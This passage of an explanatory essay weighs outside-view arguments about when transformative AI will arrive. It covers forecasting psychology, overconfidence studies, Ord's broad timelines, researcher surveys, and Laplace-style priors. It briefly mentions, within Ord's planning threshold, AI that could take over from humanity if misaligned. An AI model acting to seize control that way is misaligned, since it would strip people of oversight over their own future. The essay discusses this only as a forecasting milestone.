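# Outside-view arguments about near-term transformative AI: wide uncertainty against the poor record of predicting extraordinary events

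## The outside view and the two claims it supports

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the second half of the century or never. Most of the debate about those dates concerns AI itself, including how fast the systems are improving, how much computing power companies can buy, and which abilities are still missing. People who make outside-view arguments set those details aside and judge the forecasts by how similar forecasts have turned out.

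People use the outside view to support two claims about transformative AI. The uncertainty claim is that forecasts should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. The track-record claim is that predictions of something extraordinary happening very soon have usually failed, so new ones deserve little belief. Both are reasons for modesty, but the uncertainty claim can raise the probability of transformative AI in the next few years, while the track-record claim lowers it.

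### Origins in the psychology of prediction

The outside view comes from research on human judgement. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from earlier experiments that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

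Kahneman and Tversky used this to explain why plans run late. A planner who thinks only about the current project imagines the steps that lead to completion. But a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and many other things go right. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Few planners appreciate how much such small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky advised them to ask how long similar projects usually take, without trying to guess what in particular will go wrong.

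The two approaches are now called the inside view, which judges a case from its own details and a model of how it will unfold, and the outside view, which judges it by how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts in organisations to managers taking the inside view, treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of past cases.

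Kahneman's favourite illustration of the outside view was a failure of his own. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that in the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, he asked each member how long the rest would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert, whose own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and the others had all taken seven to ten years. Those past teams are a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the 40% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in that class.

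The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence. He argues only that a well-chosen reference class gives a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts.

### Students and their theses

Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though one knows that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

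On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, an overrun of nearly two thirds. Only 29.7% met their best estimate. Even their worst-case estimates were too short on average, at 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

The students' predictions were still informative. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer than others generally did, even though the students as a group misjudged how long they would take.

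In another experiment, Buehler and his co-authors had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of the students' thoughts were about how the work would go, and 7% were about their own past experience. When the researchers told another group to connect relevant past experiences with the prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. Observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of the past, but they expected the work to take longer than it did, so attention to past cases can replace an optimistic bias with a pessimistic one.

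Later researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a study of ways to reduce it. All of these tasks have many close precedents, such as the essays a student has already written, but there are no earlier transformative AIs to compare with.

### From a reference class to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters keep the inside view but correct it, giving case details more weight the better such details have predicted outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The correction keeps 60% of the gap between the editor's estimate and the average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

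The same reasoning applies to the width of a forecast. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, then under standard statistical assumptions the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. Moderately good information about a case, with a correlation of 0.4, therefore justifies a range only about 8% narrower than the range for the class. People narrow their ranges far more than that. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to constant repetition and prompt feedback.

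The inventors of this procedure admitted that a forecaster who follows it will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, but they replied that a fallible predictor can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. Their reply concerns best guesses. A forecaster who gives probabilities can think that an event will probably not happen this decade and still give it a 10% chance.

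The harder problem for AI is that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to use as a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among questions with little or no distributional information, and they held that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data. Their remedy was to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two unlike technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets are easier to compare, because both depend on how realistic the planning was. Both outside-view claims about AI make a similar change by using the many past forecasts instead of past arrivals.

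### How the term spread, and whether to keep it

In discussions of AI the phrase soon covered much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, a post that the Center on Long-Term Risk published, listed the things that he had heard people describe by it:

- working out a probability from the frequency of similar events
- extending a trend
- deferring to experts, markets or a large group
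- shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- averaging the results of several methods
- calling an event improbable "on priors", sometimes from intuition alone

A prior is the probability assigned before considering a particular piece of evidence, and it need not come from a reference class. Kokotajlo's list for "inside view" was as mixed as his list for "outside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both.

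Kokotajlo had nothing against most of these methods, but he objected that the label "outside view" hid which one a speaker was using and gave all of them credibility that research had established only for reference classes. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may only find the idea weird. He also criticised the common practice of averaging some outside views and some inside views with weights chosen by feel, which he did not find in the research on forecasting tournaments. He guessed that about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, and he recommended that people stop using both "outside view" and "inside view". He agreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does.

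Two readers who later reviewed *Taboo "Outside View"* on a discussion forum wanted to keep the distinction. One wrote in a comment that outside methods use patterns and inside methods use mechanisms, and that knowing which kind of argument one has helps in judging it. The other thought misuse was a poor reason to give up a useful word, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo found this milder advice sensible but stood by the stronger version. Both sides argued from remembered conversations, and nobody had counted how people use the term. Whichever side is right, anyone who appeals to an outside view should name the cases.

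The uncertainty claim can meet that demand. Its reference class is past long-range forecasts and the size of their errors, which it uses to correct for overconfidence. Kokotajlo accepts this kind of data-based bias correction. The claim doesn't need to rely on deference or trend extrapolation.

For the track-record claim, the reference class would be past predictions that something extraordinary was near. Someone who makes the claim in the strict sense can say which predictions count, how many there were and how many came true. Without that count, the claim is only a general distrust of predictions of extraordinary events. Such distrust may still be reasonable, but the evidence on reference classes does not apply to it.

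### Timelines as probability distributions

Both claims concern a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI milestone is reached. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster holds these invented beliefs about transformative AI:

| Period | Chance in each year | Chance in the period | Chance of arrival by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
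| 2029–2032 | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| 2033–2036 | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 2037–2056 | 2% | 40% | 90% |
| Later or never | | 10% | |

The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, is the end of 2036. The mode, the single most likely date, is somewhere in 2029–2032. It comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The 80% interval, from the 10% date to the 90% date, runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2056.

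The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. In 2027, the forecaster puts the chance of arrival during 2037 at 2%. But half of the original probability fell on years before 2037, so if transformative AI has not arrived by the start of that year, the hazard rate is 2% ÷ 50%, or 4%. The hazard rate can rise or fall from year to year even if the forecaster learns nothing except that the event has not yet occurred.

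A median alone gives little information about the near future. This forecaster's median is ten years away, yet the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is 10% + 6% = 16%. Another forecaster with the same median and an 80% interval of 2034 to 2039 would put that chance near zero.

### Different milestones, different events

A timeline is also hard to interpret unless its author names the milestone. Automated coding usually means that AI can do the work of human programmers, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Both terms describe abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on civilisation. High running costs, regulation, slow adoption or physical work that software cannot do may delay or prevent those effects even after AI has the abilities.

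A person whose median for automated coding is 2030 and a person whose median for transformative AI is 2045 may agree about both. If transformative AI requires automated coding, a forecaster's probability for transformative AI by any date cannot exceed their probability for automated coding by that date. So someone who gives automated coding a 50% chance by 2030 can consistently give transformative AI a 10% or 45% chance by then, but not 60%.

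Confusion between milestones can be easy to miss in an argument. In one example of trend extrapolation that Kokotajlo collected, AGI implies enormous growth in world output, so one can date AGI by extending the growth trend. This works only if the growth follows AGI without much delay. The reference class also changes with the milestone. Automated coding can look like another step in software progress, but transformative AI fits more naturally among predictions of extraordinary events, so the claim about the poor track record of such predictions applies more strongly to it.

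### How the two claims come apart

Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive in the 2040s sees almost no chance of it arriving by the end of 2029. If she learns how inaccurate long-range forecasts have been, accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's case for broad timelines, and adopts the distribution in the table, that chance rises to 16%. Becoming less certain has made her take seriously the possibility of an upheaval within three years.

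A critic can answer that people have often predicted great upheavals within a few years and have nearly always been wrong. By that reasoning, 16% is too high, and her old figure may have been closer to the truth for the years in question.

If a forecaster begins with an 80% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029, wider uncertainty and the record of failed predictions both move much of that probability to later dates. The two claims conflict for people whose best guess is later, because wider uncertainty raises their probability for the near years while the record lowers it. Even then, a critic who cites the record has to show that it applies, since a long list of failed predictions that an event would happen may be only weak evidence against giving it a 16% chance.

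## Why long-range forecasts should be wide

The uncertainty claim rests on four premises:

- People who state a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow.
- Forecasts get less accurate as the date they concern moves further away.
- Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they have kept disagreeing as new evidence came in.
- Transformative AI has no close precedent, so nobody can narrow the range by looking up how long such things usually take.

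None of these reasons favours an early date or a late one. Overconfidence is also harder to correct because transformative AI has no precedent for forecasters to practise on.

### How narrow people's ranges are

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a low and a high value and were meant to be 90% confident that the true value lay between them. The students were told to expect the true value to fall outside their range on about four of the 40 questions.

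They missed far more often than that. The true value fell inside 41% of the ranges when the answer was a percentage and 39% when it was some other quantity. Knowing the subject helped only a little. On the percentage questions, experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. The experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, which nearly cancelled the benefit. When McKenzie and colleagues described the task to another 136 students, those students expected the experts' ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time.

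If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 40% of the time must become about three times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, similarly found that people sometimes gave ranges only 40% as wide as their knowledge warranted.

These participants answered questions about existing facts, but professional forecasters show the same fault. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, which found that the forecasters had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right about two thirds of the time.

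Mandelkern and a co-author offer a kinder explanation of narrow ranges, arguing that a request for a range invites people to be informative as well as correct. If a house sells for $525,000, many buyers would still prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, though only the wide range contains the price. Soll and Klayman's results support this explanation, since they found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges.

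Readers usually have to widen a published range for it to contain the truth as often as its author claims. People are also overconfident when they spread probability over all the possible values. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people roughly matched the natural spread of outcomes but did not add enough for their uncertainty about where the distribution was centred, even though they knew they were uncertain. A forecaster who models AI progress can make the same mistake if she reports the spread her model produces and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

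### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasters seem to become more overconfident the further ahead they predict. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared professional forecasters' probability distributions for growth and inflation with outcomes from 1982 to 2022. One to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the distributions implied, so a typical error was 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. At horizons under a year, they tended to be too cautious. The margins of error are wide, and for inflation the results are compatible with no overconfidence at any horizon.

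Two years is a short horizon for an AI timeline. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts with horizons of one to five years. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Experts did do better than chance, contrary to the common summary, but the main study had no evidence about forecasts beyond five years.

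Tetlock had also asked small groups a few longer-range questions, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last outcomes became known in 2022. Both groups had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

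The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, they scored an imaginary forecaster who always gave the true frequency of the events, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
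|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy falls with distance partly because more of the events had happened after 25 years, and common events are harder to score well on than rare ones. The comparison with the true frequency adjusts for this. On borders, the participants' error was about a third smaller than the imaginary forecaster's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. Nuclear experts did better, with half the imaginary forecaster's error even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that occurred within that time and 9% to those that did not.

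Accuracy falls with distance at a rate that depends on the subject, and some people can forecast 25 years ahead better than chance. Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much more into the study. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, participants spent about a minute on each country, and the coarse probability scale led them to answer zero 65% of the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the results, attributes the high accuracy to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. AI has been changing much faster than national borders, so forecasts about it may well lose accuracy sooner.

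Hardly anyone has scored other forecasts over such long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them may be unavailable, for instance because an agency might have stopped measuring the quantity. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but it too was hard to learn from. Measurements of how accuracy declines beyond ten years therefore come largely from the hurried answers of fewer than 50 people.

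### Lasting disagreement and Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues for wide forecasts by pointing to disagreement among forecasters. He puts Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at the early end. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ord puts Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, at the late end. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

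Ord does not think either camp is ignoring the evidence. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, and many people with long timelines now give that figure. Everyone has moved towards earlier dates, but they still disagree. He concludes that the correct response to lasting expert disagreement is a broad distribution, and he gives two reasons.

Ord gives two reasons for wide forecasts. The first is that a narrow range would be arrogant. A forecaster who holds one must think it very unlikely that some of her peers see the matter more clearly than she does, "when that actually happens half the time". Many of those peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can assess. The second reason is that the experts are themselves unsure. Every leading estimate of transformative AI that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% interval at least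 50 years wide, and even Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, has an 80% interval that runs past 2050.

Taking peers who disagree seriously widens a forecast. Suppose two equally credible forecasters centre their timelines on 2030 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of three years. Giving them equal weight produces a distribution centred on 2037.5, which is 7.5 years from each forecaster's centre. Its standard deviation is √(3² + 7.5²), or about 8.1 years. Most of that width comes from the disagreement between the forecasters, which neither had included in their own estimate.

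Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different milestones, so Ord has a better example. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were still very different, though their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

For his own forecast, Ord wants a threshold that matters for planning, the point at which AI changes civilisation so much that it disrupts plans made beforehand. He first describes this with examples, any of which would do:

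- AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with ours.
- AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable.
- AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

Ord's distribution uses a stricter definition, which requires AI that could take over if misaligned and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The stricter event cannot come before the looser one, so his dates may be a little late for a reader who has the looser one in mind. Ord admits that the threshold is vague but argues that it still makes sense to plan for it, just as hikers in a valley are right to plan for a cloud on the mountain even though they may later disagree about where it began.

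His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or roughly from 2029 to 2126. The interval extends about nine years before the median and about 88 years after it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

Ord argues that ministers should not pick whichever date in the credible range suits them, just as a mayor should not ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. They also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until transformative AI is imminent. He recommends preparing for an early arrival while also starting projects that take years to have an effect, such as a new research field. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive first.

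### How the wording changes researchers' answers

Surveys of AI researchers provide the broadest evidence of disagreement. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions.

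The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Respondents were told both times to think about what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, or very nearly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with the 50% date about 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations.

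Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of the difficulties of automation. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

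A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked half the participants how likely machines were to be able to do every task within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both are ways of describing the same distribution, but the 50% date was 34 years away for people who gave probabilities and 17 years away for people who gave years. The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two versions equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

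Many AI researchers seem to have no settled timeline and to construct an answer when asked. This is a reason to widen any forecast that relies on the survey, since the choice of question alone can double the time until the median date. It also weakens Ord's argument where he draws on the survey. Disagreement among peers deserves weight because each may know something the others have missed, but if much of the spread is noise, it contains less hidden knowledge than it seems to. Averaging the answers can remove random noise but not a wording effect that pushes most people the same way.

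The combined date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That may have been a sensible response to a year of rapid progress, but such a large shift in one year shows that the earlier forecast was imprecise.

### When some forecasters know more than others

Ord treats the disagreeing experts as peers. A critic may say that some are better informed than others, because they have used the newest systems, built better models or spotted a mistake in the other side's reasoning, and that a well-informed person need not widen her forecast to accommodate the view of a badly informed person.

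The critic is right that the weights should differ, but unequal weights can still produce a wide forecast. Suppose the listener in the two-forecaster example gives the 2030 view 90% of the weight and the 2045 view 10%. The standard deviation of the mixture is then about 5.4 years, nearly twice the three years that each forecaster claimed. To get close to three, she would have to give the later view about 1%, which requires great confidence in her ability to tell who is better informed.

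In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear experts forecast better than non-experts, but experts on borders and secession did not. Both groups had qualified as experts by writing about their subject, so in 1997 their credentials would not have shown whose forecasts to prefer. Students questioned by McKenzie and colleagues expected experts' ranges to be much more reliable than they were. A forecaster may heavily discount an opposing argument if she has found a specific error in it, but she has less reason to discount people only because they disagree with her.

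### Whether wide forecasts can learn from trends

Another worry is that a wide forecast can lead people to ignore evidence. AI systems have improved quickly and measurably, and someone who answers every new result with "it could still be 3 years or 100" has stopped learning from those results.

A wide forecast can still change with new evidence. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a result that is three times as likely if the AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Her odds rise to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%, but her forecast is still wide. According to Ord, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The site's current forecast is still very broad.

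Trends narrow a forecast less than they seem to, because a trend yields a date only if it continues and the forecaster knows which point on it corresponds to transformative AI. She may be sure about next year's test scores but have little idea what score would go with a doubling of scientific progress.

The critic has a point about accountability, since Ord will not live to see the end of his 80% interval. But a wide forecast still scores worse than a narrower one that turns out to be right. If transformative AI arrives within five years, Ord's 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 80%. If it does not arrive, the scores will be reversed.

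### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics would rather forecasters gave no number at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor an established theory to base them on. The same objection applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on a forecasting tournament, likens long-range forecasts to opinion polls, which measure what people believe rather than what will happen.

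Much of the evidence supports wide long-range forecasts. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. It is also nearly impossible to check a single probability against events, because nobody can tell from one run of history whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts estimated an 11% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts estimated 18%. The experts scored better because no such attack occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had.

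Policy depends on a judgement of probability, however, even when nobody states a number. A government that makes no preparations for transformative AI in the next five years is acting as though the chance were small, and it can hide that assumption if nobody asks for a figure. Words such as "soon" and "eventually" are also too vague to score, as many old forecasts were. And the nuclear experts' record over 25 years is at least one case in which rough long-range probabilities were informative.

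Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint works better as a limit on how people use the numbers. Ord's one in five is a rough judgement, too imprecise to distinguish from one in six. If the true figure is anywhere between 10% and 30%, his five-year book project keeps 70% to 90% of its value, so writing it may well still be the right decision. A policy that makes sense at 30% but not at 10% needs better evidence than any of these forecasts can provide.

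## What a wide forecast says about the next few years

Ord's one in five does not follow from uncertainty alone. A forecaster who decides she has been too confident can keep her median and spread her probability more widely around it, which can raise the chance she gives to transformative AI within three years. She can also widen her forecast by keeping her most likely date and adding probability to the years after it, which can lower that chance.

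### Widening around the median

The lognormal distribution makes the effect easy to calculate. In a lognormal forecast, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait cannot be negative and the forecast has a long tail of late dates. The median wait and a spread, σ (sigma), define the forecast. About two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of e^σ of the median. That factor is 1.6 when σ is 0.5 and 7.4 when σ is 2.

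If the median wait is m years, the chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/m) ÷ σ). Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a median of 12 years and a horizon of 3, ln(3/12) is −1.39. Dividing by a σ of 0.5 gives −2.77, and only about 0.3% of a bell curve lies below that point. A larger σ gives a much higher chance, though the median is still 12 years:

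| σ | 80% interval | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 12 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 to 23 years | 0.3% | 4% | 50% | 97% |
| 1.08 | 3 to 48 years | 10% | 21% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 to 156 years | 24% | 33% | 50% | 68% |

Widening a forecast around a fixed median raises the chance of arrival within any period shorter than the median, though never above 50%, and lowers it within any longer period. This follows from the formula, which divides ln(t/m) by σ. When the horizon is shorter than the median, ln(t/m) is negative, and a larger σ brings the result closer to zero, which raises the probability towards 50%. When the horizon is longer, ln(t/m) is positive, so a larger σ lowers the probability towards 50%.

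The middle row roughly matches the early part of Ord's forecast in the Forethought essay, which gives a 10% chance within 3 years and a 20% chance within 5. But his 80% interval extends to 100 years, while the row's ends at 48. A lognormal with the same median would need a σ of about 1.65 to reach 100 years, which would raise the chance within 3 years to 20%, twice Ord's figure. So someone's median and latest plausible date aren't enough to work out what they expect in the next few years.

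### Keeping something else fixed

If the median is only 2 years away, widening the forecast lowers the chance of arrival within 3 years, from 79% when σ is 0.5 to 61% when σ is 1.5.

Widening the forecast also lowers the near-term chance of transformative AI if the forecaster keeps the mode fixed instead of the median. Suppose the mode is 4 years away. As σ rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance within 3 years falls from 14% to 10%, because the median moves from about 5 years to about 11.

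People often quote a mode as if it were a median. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of its arriving by then, and his median is 2030. Someone who treats 2028 as the median will put the chance of arrival by then at about 50%, nearly twice his figure.

A third forecaster may be confident about the earliest plausible date and unsure about everything later. If she keeps the probability of transformative AI within 3 years at 10% while widening her forecast from σ = 0.5 to σ = 2, her probability for within 10 years falls from 87% to 25%.

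Evidence that people's ranges are too narrow doesn't show whether their forecasts are too early or too late, which is a reason to keep the median when widening the range. But this evidence doesn't supply a median, so a forecaster who has none she trusts needs some other way to get a number.

### Counting the years without success

One approach uses only how long people have been trying to build AGI without success. It goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

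Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after S successes in N trials is (S + 1)/(N + 2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values of that chance, from 0 to 100%, are equally plausible. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2025 the field had gone about 70 years without producing AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/73, and so on. The chance that m years in a row fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × …, which simplifies to 71/(71 + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(71 + m), or about 7% in 5 years and 12% in 10.

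The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same numbers by assuming instead that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait for AGI. After n years, the wait will end within another m years only if more than n/(n + m) of it is already over, which has probability m/(n + m). For n = 70, this is 6.7% within 5 years and 12.5% within 10. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, an online discussion, suggests that the small difference comes from how the two rules count the first and last days.

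### What counts as a trial, and when the count starts

Laplace's rule has a defect when the record is a stretch of time, because its answer depends on how that time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten failed years and gets 10/21, or 48%. Their answers differ because, before looking at the record, the first thought an earthquake 50% likely in any decade and the second thought it 91% likely.

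Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by treating time as continuous. After T years without an event, they put the chance of one within another t years at t/(T + t), the same formula as Gott's. For AI, the size of the trial now makes little difference because the record is long. If each trial is a decade, seven failures give a chance of 1/9, or 11%, for the next decade, compared with 12% if each trial is a year.

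The starting date matters much more. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, discusses several dates besides 1956. Applying both rules to them, with the count running to the end of 2025, gives these chances of AGI within ten years:

| Count from | Reason for the date | Laplace | Gott |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 27.0% | 27.8% |
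| 1956 | AI research began | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began to treat reasoning as a system of symbols | 2.6% | 2.6% |

One could start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The chance would then be close to zero, but only because each ancient year would count as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by economic growth, technological progress or population, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to 139 to 220 modern years.

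Counting people instead of years can raise the estimated chance of AGI soon. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that far more people think about AI timelines now than in the past. If a person living now is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of everyone who ever wonders about the date of AGI, and the total doubles every ten years, Gott's reasoning gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. The same reasoning applied to calendar years gives 12.5%.

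### Why Davidson rejects Laplace's starting point

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He asked what that person should believe about AGI in 2021. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

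After 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Seventy years of failure correct only some of that initial optimism.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower chance of success in the first trial, which he bases on several reference classes. This makes the starting belief "semi-informative", in contrast to Laplace's attempt to assume nothing. His reference classes suggest the following chances for the first year:

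| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 |
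| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two assumed cases in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians resolve open ones | About 1/170 |

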